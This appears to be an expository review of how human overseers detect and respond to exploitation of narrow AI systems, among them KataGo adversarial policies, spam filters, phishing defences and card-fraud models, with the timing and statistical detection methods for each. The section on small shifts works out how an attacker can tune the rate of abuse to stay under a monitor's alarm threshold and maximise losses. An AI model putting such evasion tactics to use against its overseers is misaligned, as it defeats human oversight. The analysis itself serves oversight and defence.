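# Human overseers detecting and countering the exploitation of narrow AI in real time

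## What narrow AI is, how it is exploited, and what an overseer can do

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that does one bounded task, such as playing Go or scoring card payments, and has no goals outside that task. Other examples are spam filters, chess engines, trading algorithms and the software that steers driverless cars. Some of these systems far exceed people at their task, but a narrow AI can still have a weakness that an opponent discovers and exploits repeatedly. Organisations often keep a person in charge of such systems, partly to catch this exploitation, but the research on how much that person can do about it is scattered.

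An *exploit* is a repeatable way of making a system fail that works because of a particular weakness, not because the opponent is better at the task. A beginner who beats a poker program every evening by the same method has an exploit, whereas a single win is probably due to good cards. The *exploiter* is the person or program that uses the method. The *overseer* is a person who watches the running system and has the authority and the means to intervene. A commentator who sees that a Go program is about to lose is not an overseer, nor is a bank employee who reads the fraud alerts but cannot block a card.

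Simplified cases from a game, a spam filter and a payment system look like this:

| | Poker | Email | Card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | A program that plays one form of poker | A filter that scores each message and blocks those above a threshold | A model that scores each purchase for the risk of fraud |
| Exploit | Betting heavily with good cards only, against a program that calls too many large bets | Padding an advertisement with harmless text until its score falls below the threshold | Splitting a theft into many purchases, each too small to raise the score |
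| Exploiter | The opposing player | The spammer, or software that writes the variants | A thief with stolen card numbers |
| Overseer | An operator who can take over the program's seat | An administrator who can hold messages and add rules | A fraud analyst who can decline payments and block cards |

### Average skill and worst-case skill

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) considers a strategy that calls every bet, whatever its cards. This strategy breaks even in the long run against an opponent who also only calls, but it loses heavily to the best counter-strategy, which is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything whenever the chance of winning is above one half. That happens on half of the hands, and the player who bets wins three quarters of those. Each player starts with 200 big blinds (the big blind is the larger of the two forced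 bets and the usual unit in poker), so the average gain per hand is ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds, a quarter of the calling player's chips.

Let *u*(*s*, *t*) be the average winnings of strategy *s* against strategy *t*. The average skill of *s* is the mean of *u*(*s*, *t*) over the opponents it ordinarily meets, and its worst-case skill is the minimum over all possible opponents. Game theorists measure worst-case skill by *exploitability*. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) defines this as how much better the best possible counter-strategy does than the value of the game, which is the result when both sides play perfectly. In two-player poker with alternating seats that value is zero, so exploitability is the best counter-strategy's average winnings, which are 50 big blinds a hand against a strategy that always calls.

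A program's results against other programs are very little help in judging how exploitable it is. *DeepStack* (2017), which describes a poker program of that name, compares two earlier programs, Act1 and Slumbot, which had placed near the top of an annual computer poker competition. Head to head, they were within 0.02 big blinds a game of each other. When tested with a method that searches for a strong counter-strategy, Act1 was less exploitable than Slumbot by 1.3 big blinds a game. Several competition entries were more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. The search method gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so the true figures could be worse and the true gap between Act1 and Slumbot could be different. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) warns that in games with hidden information generally, a program's record against other programs can be a misleading guide to its robustness.

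In Go, where both players see the whole board, results can still be *non-transitive*, as in rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so nobody can rank the players from best to worst. Wang and colleagues showed this with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, on games against fixed copies of KataGo, using less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. KataGo beats human professionals, yet one of the paper's authors, a novice at Go, beat the adversary. After more than 2,300 games on a public server, the adversary ranked about 17 kyu, which is a novice's rank. It beats KataGo only because KataGo badly misjudges a rare kind of position.

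Wang and colleagues treat the circle as their test for an exploit. A program that was simply stronger than KataGo would have beaten the novice too, and they say they would hesitate to call that an attack. The test can miss exploiters, however, because an exploiter may also be a good player. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a program for two very small poker games that won more than its baseline against each of a set of simple, flawed opponents. In the larger game, it also came close to holding its own against a Nash equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. No novice would beat such a program, so it would fail the test despite being an exploiter.

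Training leaves such holes because a learning system practices only the situations in its training data, and a strange opponent can take it outside them. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of Go programs that learn only by imitating human games. They can have serious difficulty with an opponent who just mirrors their moves, because mirroring is so bad that people hardly ever try it, and the game records don't show how to punish it. In this respect a weak player has an advantage over a strong one, who would steer the game toward familiar positions.

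KataGo had this weakness even though it learned by self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself. Wang and colleagues explain why one might expect self-play to prevent such weaknesses. Idealised versions of it provably converge to an equilibrium, and other researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. They allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. However, a separate team had trained an attacker that won 90 percent of its games against a replica of AlphaZero, another self-taught program, when the replica chose its moves without looking ahead.

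Nobody can measure the size of such a weakness in advance, either. Researchers can compute exploitability exactly in some small games, but Go has roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, too many for an exact calculation. Any exploit they find gives a lower bound on the system's exploitability, and a failed search is only weak evidence that no exploit exists.

A system's overall error rate can hide an exploitable weakness, because the rate depends on the mix of cases and the exploiter controls part of that mix. Suppose a spam filter makes a mistake on one ordinary message in 1,000 and lets through every message that uses a certain trick. If one message in 100,000 uses the trick, the overall error rate is 0.101 percent instead of 0.1, and no overseer will notice the difference. If spammers catch on and one message in ten uses the trick, the error rate rises to about 10 percent, although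 the filter has not changed.

### What an intervention is for

An overseer who suspects an exploit may want to save the current round, stop the current attack, or permanently fix the weakness. Each goal requires different powers and a different amount of time.

To save the round, the overseer must *override* the AI by replacing its decision before it takes effect, for example by playing another move or declining a payment that the model would have approved. This requires control over that individual decision and enough skill to make a better one. The overseer must act while the round is still open, which may be an hour in a Go game or a second or two at a card terminal.

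An overseer who stops the attack accepts the loss of one round and tries to prevent another. They might block an account, switch the system off, or write a *rule update*, an explicit condition that acts beside or on top of the learned model. The deadline depends on how quickly the exploiter comes back. The overseer's understanding can be partial. For example, an analyst who sees that the thefts all pass through one shop can block the shop without knowing why the model scored the purchases as safe. But stopping the attack involves broader power than an override does, because it also affects people who have done nothing wrong, such as the shop's honest customers.

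Fixing the weakness requires a *patch*, a change to the system itself, usually made by retraining. This takes access to the model, the data and the computers, and an overseer on shift often has none of these. It also takes an accurate idea of what the weakness is, and some weaknesses are much harder to fix than others. Gleave, McLean and colleagues reported in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) that a hard-coded rule had blocked one of the two exploits they found in KataGo. The other still worked in July 2023, after their own team and the program's lead developer had tried to fix it.

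Achieving one aim doesn't guarantee the others, and sometimes they conflict. An override can win one game but leave the exploit available for the next. Blocking an exploiter at the first sign of trouble protects the next customer, but it also deprives engineers of examples they could use to identify the weakness. Letting the attack run a little longer would provide those examples but cost more money. Unless overseers decide beforehand which aim comes first, they will have to do so during the attack.

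### Services under human direction, or systems that act alone

Some of the interest in human overseers comes from a dispute about what kind of AI people will want to build and whether they will keep humans in charge of it.

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, that bounded AI services under human direction can together supply whatever people might want from a single autonomous agent. People value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no one service needs every ability. Generality requires a way to develop new services as people ask for them, and Drexler counts that development as another service. In his view, a self-modifying agent with open-ended goals would add difficulty and risk while offering "no compelling value". Separate components also give people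 more places to intervene, since they can test each part, limit the information it receives and have independent systems check one another.

Drexler distinguishes three ways for people to be involved: participating in a process, which can slow it down; guiding it by setting its objectives; and monitoring it in order to intervene for safety. An overseer's role is closest to monitoring, though Drexler drew the distinction for AI research and says that systems acting in the world raise other concerns. He expects competition to favour direct control by machines in missile guidance and financial trading, where speed matters. He reserves strategic decisions for people, since the stakes are higher, there is less hurry, and a system able to make excellent decisions could equally offer people excellent options.

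Branwen argues that people will not stay in charge for long. His essay distinguishes *tool AI*, which only gives answers for people to act on, from *agent AI*, which acts for itself. The economic part of his argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes over each decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm only doubles the system's speed. In general, if the person's share of the time is *h*, the speedup can never exceed 1/*h*. Firms that remove the person outcompete those that don't. Branwen is therefore unsurprised by the Knight Capital debacle, in which a trading firm's losses mounted faster than its staff could intervene, because a firm in that business cannot keep many people in the loop and stay competitive. He adds that people who rubber-stamp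 a machine's choices lose the skill to check them, until they spoil more decisions than they rescue, and he interprets the history of human-engine chess teams this way.

Branwen also argues that a system that acts should become more capable than one that learns from a fixed collection of data, because it can choose which data to gather and which situations to explore. KataGo doesn't fit this argument well, because it learned by playing and the gap remained. He accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but he expects the pressure towards them to persist.

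The two writers agree on more than their titles suggest, since both expect machines to take the fast decisions. They differ over how much supervision will survive elsewhere, and exploitation creates a problem for Drexler that ordinary error does not. He notes that when *N* copies of a system pool their experience, and engineers promptly correct the cause of each new error, the chance that any one copy meets a given error is at most 1/*N*. This holds for errors that turn up by accident, but an exploiter looks for an error and can repeat it on copy after copy until somebody corrects it, so the protection depends on how quickly somebody finds out.

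Branwen's case depends on people being too slow or too unskilled to be worth their cost, and that varies from task to task. A person has time to think during a Go game, for example, but not during a high-frequency trade. For any particular system, the dispute is therefore about whether a person can notice that someone is exploiting it, even though it normally outperforms them, and whether they can then act before the loss is irreversible. Evidence can answer both questions.

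## The time an overseer has

An overseer who understands a system well can still act too late. To save a round, the overseer has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and do something about it, all before the loss is final. The condition is

*T*<sub>notice</sub> + *T*<sub>diagnose</sub> + *T*<sub>act</sub> < *W*

where *W* is the *intervention window*, the time between the first sign an overseer could see and the point after which nobody can prevent the loss. Suppose a thief has taken over a customer's bank account and ordered a transfer, which the bank will send in 30 minutes. An analyst notices the alert after 10 minutes, spends 15 minutes reading the account's history, and needs another 10 to get a hold approved. That makes 35 minutes, and the money has gone. The analyst could have met the deadline by holding the transfer first and reading the history afterwards.

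The time an overseer has starts at the first visible sign of an exploit, which may appear long after the exploit began. The *detection delay* is the time from the start of exploitation until the overseer knows of it, so it can last weeks even if the overseer notices the first sign within a minute.

The time an overseer has depends on which loss they want to prevent. In phishing, an attacker lures people to a fake website and steals the passwords they type there. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tracked visitors to fake sites that imitated one large financial company. When a fraudulent transaction followed, it came 5.19 days after the victim's visit on average, although the earliest came in less than an hour. An overseer has seconds to stop a visitor from typing a password, but often has days to lock the account before the attacker uses it.

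Most exploiters come back, and then there is no single deadline. The window gives way to a running total:

loss = loss per round × rounds played before the response takes effect

If a poker program loses $2 a hand to an exploiter and plays 200 hands an hour, an operator who takes three hours to respond loses $1,200, and one who takes two hours loses $800. These losses include the hands played before the operator could have noticed anything. The hourly loss is constant if the pace is steady, but attackers who find a method that works tend to use it more, and later hours then cost far more than early ones.

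### The four-phase cycle

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes Facebook's defences against spam and phishing at the time. Software checked every action on the site, such as posting a link or sending a friend request, using trained models and rules that analysts wrote. It made 25 billion checks a day. The paper divides the contest with an attacker into four phases, which can repeat indefinitely.

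| Phase | What happens | Who controls it | What the defender tries to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The attack runs and nobody has detected it | Attacker | Shorten it, with better user reports and software that looks for unusual patterns |
| Detect | The defender knows of the attack but is still building a response | Attacker | Shorten it, by building and releasing new models faster |
| Defense | The response works and the attacker has not yet realised | Defender | Lengthen it, by hiding the response |
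| Mutate | The attacker has realised and is looking for a way round | Defender | Lengthen it, by relying on things that are expensive for the attacker to change |

The name "Detect" is a little misleading, because that phase starts after detection. The attacker still controls it, since harmful messages keep arriving while the defender trains a model. The timing condition's time to notice falls in the Attack phase, and its time to diagnose and act falls in the Detect phase.

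Defenders want the first two phases short and the last two long because the attacker earns money only in the first two. Stein and colleagues aim to make attacks unprofitable, which doesn't require stopping every one. Suppose the Attack phase lasts 8 hours, Detect 2, Defense 4 and Mutate 10. The attacker is in control for 10 hours out of 24, or 42 percent. If the defender detects the attack after 3 hours instead of 8, the share falls to 5 hours out of 19, or 26 percent. If the defender leaves detection alone but picks a response that takes the attacker 34 hours to get round, the share falls to 10 hours out of 48, or 21 percent. A slow overseer can therefore make up for some of the delay by choosing a response that takes longer to get round.

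In an early phishing campaign on Facebook, phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines from stolen accounts, and Facebook filtered the messages by their text. The phishers then broke up the text with stray punctuation, HTML tags and images. Facebook responded by using users' spam reports and the network addresses the messages came from. This forced the phishers to send through networks of hijacked computers, which cost them more than rewording a message. In a talk titled *Protecting the Graph*, Stein (2011) described the attackers' costs as "Domains & URLs are cheap. Text is cheaper!"

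An overseer can hide the response simply by letting a suspected phisher see his own messages on the site while blocking them from his intended victims. If the phisher sends a test message to check whether the attack still works, it appears to go through.

### One phishing attack, hour by hour

Stein and colleagues plot the number of phishing messages sent each hour in one coordinated attack. The attack began with a small set of accounts, which sent links to a fake page. Some recipients typed in their passwords, and the attacker used their accounts to send more messages. Within a couple of hours the attack was growing exponentially. Facebook's system detected it in hour 8 and responded immediately, then improved the response to return the stolen accounts to their owners. The volume fell as the attacker ran out of accounts.

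The defenders chose this single attack as an illustration, so hour 8 is not a typical detection delay. They also credit the detection to the system and mention no analyst. Giles reported in *Facebook releases cyber-security system details*, published in New Scientist the same year, that a team of 30 people oversaw Facebook's defences, which could act without checking with any of them. At the peak of 650,000 checks a second, each person would have had to review more than 21,000 decisions a second.

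Giles also describes an attack in April 2011 in which users pasted code into their browsers, believing it would get them a free iPad, and the code sent the same offer to their friends. Stein told him that such attacks can produce millions of messages a minute. Facebook's software began to assemble a signature for the spam within seconds, using the links, keywords such as "free" and "iPad", and users' spam reports. At that rate, a person who took ten minutes to do the same would have let through tens of millions of messages. People at Facebook still shaped the response, but by writing rules and training models that acted on the messages for them.

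### Speed against accuracy

Stein and colleagues say that speed of detection and response can matter more than a classifier's accuracy. While engineers refine the model, damage accumulates and the attack changes, so their training examples go out of date. Engineers who perfect the defence against one attack also neglect others.

In their example, a false-positive rate of 2 percent today, on an attack affecting 1,000 users, is better than 1 percent tomorrow, when the same attack affects 100,000. The first response wrongly hits 20 people and the second wrongly hits 1,000. To wrongly hit only 20, the later response would need a false-positive rate of 0.02 percent, a hundredth of the early response's rate. Even a perfect classifier tomorrow would arrive after the attack had reached 99,000 more people.

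An attack that grows 100-fold in a day doubles about every 3.6 hours. If *d* is the doubling time, responding *h* hours sooner spares a share 1 − 2<sup>−*h*/*d*</sup> of the people the attack would otherwise have reached. Responding one hour sooner spares about 17 percent, and 3.6 hours sooner spares half. The share is the same whether the overseer responds in hour 5 or hour 20, but the number of people spared is much larger in hour 20. If an attack proceeds at a steady pace instead, an hour saved at the end of a day spares only one victim in 24. The 17 percent applies only during the growth stage, because an attack eventually runs out of people to reach.

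The example doesn't apply to every detection rule. A false alarm rate is normally the share of innocent cases that a detector flags, so the number of people wrongly flagged depends on how many innocent people the rule examines. Stein and colleagues assume that this number grows with the attack, which is reasonable for a rule that examines only the accounts an attack has touched. But suppose a rule screens 10 million ordinary messages a day, whatever the size of the attack. With a 2 percent false alarm rate, it wrongly blocks 200,000 messages on the first day to spare 99,000 people from being phished. Whether that is worth doing can't be decided from the growth rate alone, because it also depends on how much worse it is to be phished than to lose a message.

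### When waiting is right

An overseer rarely knows for certain that an exploit is under way. Let *p* be the probability that it is, *C* the cost of responding if it isn't, and *L*(*t*) the further loss over the next *t* hours if it is and nobody responds. Suppose that *t* hours of investigation would settle the matter. Responding now has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and waiting has an expected cost of *pL*(*t*), so waiting is right when

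*pL*(*t*) < (1 − *p*)*C*

Suppose a fraud analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that thieves are using a certain shop to cash in stolen cards. Blocking the shop by mistake would cost $50,000, so the expected cost of blocking it now is $40,000. If the thieves are taking a steady $1,000 an hour, waiting a day has an expected cost of $4,800, and the analyst could investigate for up to 200 hours before blocking became the better choice. If the thefts start at $1,000 an hour but grow 100 times in a day, like the attack in the Facebook example, the day's loss is about $516,000 and the expected cost of waiting is about $103,000. Blocking the shop now is then better than waiting a day, but an investigation that takes less than about 19 hours is still worth doing first. This calculation somewhat overstates the case for waiting, because real investigations often end without an answer.

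Slow attacks give the overseer the most time but produce few visible signs. Giles reports an experiment by Yazan Boshmaf and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, who built 102 programs that posed as people on Facebook and sent friend requests. Over seven weeks the programs made about 3,000 friends and collected some 46,500 email addresses from users' profiles, and Facebook's defences did not stop them. They collected about 950 addresses a day, so taking an extra day to check would have let them collect about 2 percent of the total. Stein said Facebook could recognise such programs because strangers reject so many of their requests, but this was a prediction about future attacks.

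False alarms can also do a lot of harm because there are so many innocent cases. If Facebook's software had wrongly blocked one action in every 100,000, it would have blocked 250,000 a day. An overseer therefore has a stronger reason to wait before applying a rule to everybody than before applying one to a few dozen suspicious accounts.

Whether the overseer can undo the response matters most, since it largely determines *C*. Facebook's responses ranged from asking users to prove they were human, to blocking one action, to disabling the account. An overseer can use the mild ones on thin evidence and keep the severe ones for later. Stein's talk describes a way to widen the intervention window when the software has not yet classified a link as bad. Links passed through an intermediate step that Facebook controlled, so the company could warn users or block the site even after the message had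 reached them.

Facebook could also gather evidence while it acted, by exempting a small group of users, called a *holdout*, from a new rule. If the rule is right, people should reject the friend requests it would have blocked in the holdout group. Gathering this evidence leaves that group exposed to the attack.

Some fixes are hard to reverse, and rushing them can do more damage than the attack. A bad update to a machine that keeps people alive, for example, could kill someone. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to patch a critical software flaw at once if attackers are already using it, and to install updates by default, but it makes exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*.

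A response also alerts the exploiter that the defender has noticed, and the overseer can't undo that. The quickest rule to write usually targets something superficial, like a phrase in the messages, which the exploiter can change in minutes. Suppose a rule about wording takes effect after 2 hours and works for 3 hours before the exploiter gets round it, while a rule about network addresses takes 6 hours and works for 72. If the cycle keeps repeating, the attacker is in control for 40 percent of the time under the first rule and 8 percent under the second. Stein and colleagues want both speed and durability, and they warn against fitting a model too closely to superficial features. In the phishing attack they plot, the defenders responded immediately and improved the response later. That approach works well if the early rule doesn't reveal how the later one will work.

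### How the windows have changed since 2011

Oest and colleagues measured phishing between October 2018 and September 2019. The average attack lasted 21 hours from first victim to last, and the industry's defences detected it almost nine hours in, after it had lured about 63 percent of its victims. Browser warnings then took several hours to reach full strength. Attacks were still 72 percent as effective an hour after detection as they were just before it, and 44 percent as effective after two hours. They fell below 10 percent only after about seven hours. Detection and response together therefore took around 16 of the 21 hours.

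Li and Bawa (2024) of Google give a much shorter figure in *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*, where they write that the average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes. Chrome's standard protection had relied on a list of dangerous sites stored on the user's device and refreshed every 30 to 60 minutes. Even if Google listed a site the instant it appeared, the user would wait 15 to 30 minutes on average for the next refresh, and by then the site would usually be gone. Google changed Chrome to check its central list in real time, and expected this to block 25 percent more phishing attempts.

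A central list still contains only sites that a person or an automated system has already found. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, announced that a small language model on the user's device would examine suspicious pages as they opened. The model passes its findings to Google's servers, which decide whether to show a warning, and no human oversees any step.

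Google doesn't explain how it measured the 10 minutes, and academic researchers have found that phishing sites last longer. In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) checked 286,237 phishing addresses every 30 minutes after an industry clearing house listed them. The median site survived for another 5.46 hours, and the mean was 54 hours because a minority lasted for weeks. Sites that vanish within minutes may never reach a clearing house, which would explain part of the difference. Lee and colleagues also found that Google's blocklist caught only 18 percent of the sites, after 4.5 days on average, and that 84 percent were already offline by then. Sites that changed their appearance more than 100 times had a median life of 17 days, compared with about two hours for those that barely changed. These changes probably help a site survive, although a site that survives longer also has more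 time to change.

Other scams have remained slow. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) traced 5,854 web domains from reported scam text messages and found a median lifetime of 118 days. It cites an earlier study that found a median of about half an hour, so the result depends heavily on the method of measurement. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that blocklists took a median of 16.3 days to detect domains that attackers had registered for phishing. That count starts at registration, however, and an attacker may register a domain well before using it.

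The clearest recent data on how this time is shrinking come from computer intrusions in general, where the weakness is usually in ordinary software rather than in a narrow AI. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report from Google's incident-response business, covers cases in which one criminal group breaks into a network and hands the access to another, which might then install ransomware. The median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in itself. An overseer therefore no longer has hours to deal with a minor alert before the second group gains access, although the damage comes later. Mandiant also reports that the median time an intruder spent in a network before discovery rose from 11 to 14 days, largely because of espionage and North Korean workers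 posing as ordinary IT staff.

Defenders also have less time between learning of a software flaw and seeing attackers use it. The UK NCSC puts that interval at days and says that AI will almost certainly reduce it further. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time to exploit a flaw was 63 days in 2018 and has since become negative, which means that attackers typically exploit a flaw before defenders have any sign of it. The New Zealand NCSC therefore tells organisations to assume that attackers will get in, and to have a plan for responding and recovering.

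When people remain in the process, their part can be the slowest. In *INFERMAL* (2025), researchers reported 768 phishing domains to the domains' registrars. The reported domains stayed up for 70 minutes on average and unreported ones for 61, so the reports made little difference. The researchers suggest that the registrars may already have been receiving automatic warnings.

*PhishLumos* (2025) tested software that starts from one phishing address and writes rules to find the rest of the campaign. It took about a minute per address and produced its rules a median of 8 days (192.8 hours) before analysts at Japan's computer emergency response centre first confirmed the sites as malicious. Some of those 8 days must have passed before the addresses reached an analyst, so the figure overstates how long expert diagnosis takes. The rules also found 77,391 addresses that were not in the original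 data, and at least one of 90 security engines later flagged 80.5 percent of them. Someone would have to examine the other 15,000 or so to tell whether they are phishing sites that every engine missed or innocent sites that the rules wrongly caught.

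## Noticing an exploit from results

Bad results are the clearest sign that something is wrong with a system, and noticing them takes no expertise. A person who can't follow a Go program's moves can still see that it lost, and a manager who knows nothing about fraud models can count disputed payments. But good systems also fail by chance, so the overseer has to decide how many bad results indicate a problem.

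### Telling exploitation from bad luck

Suppose a Go program normally loses 1 game in 100, and an exploiter beats it in 95 games out of 100. A loss is 95 times as likely if someone is exploiting the program as if nobody is, and a win is about one-twentieth as likely. The overseer can add up the evidence from game to game by taking the natural logarithm (ln) of these ratios. Each loss adds ln(0.95/0.01) = 4.55 points, and each win subtracts 2.99.

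In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald built the *sequential probability ratio test* on this sum. The tester sets two thresholds, then updates the total after every game until it rises above the upper one, which means exploitation, or falls below the lower one, which means normal play. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that if the games are independent, no test with the same error rates needs fewer games on average (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*).

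Wald's test assumes that the exploiter was there from the first game or never came. In practice a program may play normally for months first. A run of 500 wins would take its total to about −1,490, and an exploiter could then win some 330 games before the total got back to zero. E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with the *CUSUM* chart (short for "cumulative sum"), which never lets the total fall below zero:

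new score = max(0, old score + points for this case)

The overseer raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold. If that is 9.21 points, the alarm in this example comes after game 6:

| Game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Win | Win | Loss | Win | Loss | Loss |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 4.55 | 1.57 | 6.12 | 10.68 |

A lower threshold would catch the exploiter sooner but would also produce more alarms from bad luck. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, studied how good this trade-off can be. The shortest possible average detection delay, counted in cases, is roughly

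ln(*A*) / *D*

*A* is the average number of cases between false alarms when nobody is exploiting the system. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between exploited and normal outcomes, which is the average number of points that each case adds once exploitation has begun. If the system fails at a rate *p* normally and *q* under exploitation, then

*D* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

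*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the same theory to errors in machine-written text, explains the formula: keeping false alarms as rare as *A* requires ln(*A*) points of evidence, and each case supplies *D* points.

Lorden's delay assumes the worst possible starting point and history before it. He proved that, when *A* is large, no rule can beat the formula and Page's chart matches it. Moustakides showed in 1986 that, with the right threshold, the chart is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for any *A*.

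For the Go program, *D* is about 4.2. If the overseer accepts one false alarm in 10,000 games, ln(*A*) is 9.21 and the formula gives 2.2 games. Two straight losses score 9.11, just short of 9.21, so the alarm usually comes after about three games. A cruder rule, which raises the alarm after any two losses in a row, gives a false alarm about once in 10,100 games and catches the exploiter after 2.2 games on average. Halving the false alarm rate would delay detection by only another sixth of a game.

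An overseer who tracks wins and losses could notice an exploiter like KataGo's adversary within an evening. Each result comes only after the game ends, so the overseer can stop the attack from continuing but can't save the games already lost. Results alone also can't distinguish an exploiter from a much stronger opponent, because both can win 95 percent of their games. To tell them apart, the overseer has to look at how the games were lost or how the opponent does against other players.

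The chart also needs a value for the exploited loss rate, which the overseer rarely knows in advance. The overseer can use the lowest rate worth catching, since a higher rate will cross the threshold sooner. Lorden instead proposed testing a range of possible rates at once and raising the alarm when any of them fits well enough. For large *A*, this is nearly as fast as using a chart set to the true rate.

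### Small shifts

Suppose instead that a payment system's fraud rate rises from 0.10 percent to 0.15 percent. *D* falls to about 0.000108, so nearly 39,000 payments provide as much evidence as one Go game.

Lorden's formula breaks down here if *A* is still 10,000, because it gives a delay more than eight times as long as *A*. An alarm that ignored the payments and rang at random once in every 10,000 would do better. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, explain that Lorden assumed a fixed shift while *A* grew. When the shift is tiny, the delay depends on the product of *A* and *D*. They prove that two older approximations become exact as the shift shrinks:

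*A* ≈ (e<sup>*h*</sup> − *h* − 1) / *D*′

delay ≈ (e<sup>−*h*</sup> + *h* − 1) / *D*

Here *h* is the threshold on the chart, and *D*′ is the average number of points a normal case takes away. *D*′ is close to *D* when the shift is small. The overseer finds the *h* that gives the desired *A* and puts it into the second equation.

For *A* = 10,000, the delay is about 4,100 payments. But a busy system might process 100 payments a second, and the overseer would then get a false alarm every 100 seconds, which is too often to be workable. To get one only every 34 days or so, the overseer needs an *A* of about 290 million. The delay is then about 85,000 payments, or 14 minutes, and the thieves make about 43 more fraudulent payments than usual before the alarm.

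A thief can take more by stealing more slowly. If the rise in the fraud rate, *d*, is small, *D* is about *d*²/2*p*, so halving *d* cuts *D* to a quarter. By Lorden's formula, this makes the delay four times as long, so the thief takes twice as much before anyone notices. The more exact equations make the gain a little smaller. If the fraud rate rises to only 0.125 percent, the delay is about 275,000 payments instead of 85,000, and there are 69 extra frauds instead of 43.

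This has a limit, since no shift, however small, can make the delay longer than *A*. Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker covert when the delay grows in proportion to *A* instead of its logarithm, and they show that total damage peaks roughly where an attacker becomes covert. In the payment example, the thief does best by adding only about 6 frauds per million payments. This goes unnoticed for nearly 8 days on average and yields about 410 frauds, almost ten times as many as the original attack. A thief who steals more slowly ends up with less. The maximum damage grows with the square root of *A*, so an overseer can halve it by accepting four times as many false alarms.

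These figures apply when the thief knows *A*, the overseer's chart is tuned to the thief's exact rate, and the normal rate is steady. Real fraud varies with the hour and the season, so a chart with a fixed baseline will raise alarms more often than *A* suggests.

Luck hides an exploit in the same way when results vary a lot. The poker program in an earlier example lost $2 a hand to an exploiter at 200 hands an hour. Suppose its winnings have a standard deviation of $40 a hand. For a shift in an average, *D* is half the square of the shift measured in standard deviations, so here it is 0.00125. If the operator accepts one false alarm every 10,000 hands, the chart takes about 1,500 hands to raise an alarm. That is more than seven hours, in which the program loses about $3,000.

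An overseer can shorten the delay by watching smaller groups of cases. Suppose the extra frauds that raised the overall rate to 0.15 percent all pass through a group of shops handling 1 percent of payments. The fraud rate in that group jumps from 0.1 percent to 5.1 percent. A separate chart for the group, with the same *A*, needs about 130 of its payments, which arrive in a little over two minutes instead of 14. The overseer doesn't know beforehand which group to watch, but can run a chart for each. This hardly raises the number of false alarms per payment, because each chart gives a false alarm only once in 290 million of its own payments. Separate charts won't help if the thief spreads the thefts evenly across the groups.

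### Results that arrive late

The 14-minute figure is correct only if the overseer knows at once which payments are fraudulent. In online shopping, a common sign of fraud is a *chargeback*, in which the cardholder's bank returns the money. As *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains, the cardholder has to notice the misuse and then dispute the payment with the bank. This can take weeks. The wait for the true outcome of a case is called the *label delay*.

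*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured a similar delay in a real fraud detection system, from the first fraud on a card until somebody blocked the card. Only 1 percent of compromised cards were blocked within an hour and 30 percent within a day. Blocking took a week to ten days for a large majority. In the payment example, the thieves add about 4,300 frauds a day. Waiting ten days for labels therefore lets through about 43,000 extra frauds, compared with 43 during the 14 minutes that the chart needs.

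Late labels can also make an attack look like an improvement. If 30 percent of frauds come to light within a day and yesterday's true fraud rate was 0.15 percent, the overseer will see 0.045 percent this morning, less than half the normal final rate of 0.10 percent. The right comparison is with the 0.03 percent that earlier days showed when they were one day old. Leaving out the unsettled payments has the opposite effect and makes the fraud rate look too high. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) notes that fraud labels arrive quickly, while most genuine payments count as genuine only after a fixed period, so recent payments with known outcomes contain too many frauds.

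Investigators provide quicker labels when they check the payments a model has flagged. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues proposed a way to learn from both these labels and delayed ones, according to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022). *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses a system of this kind, with one classifier trained on investigators' recent findings and another on the older, delayed labels. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much each classifier contributes to a payment's score. The first classifier helps the system keep up as fraud changes.

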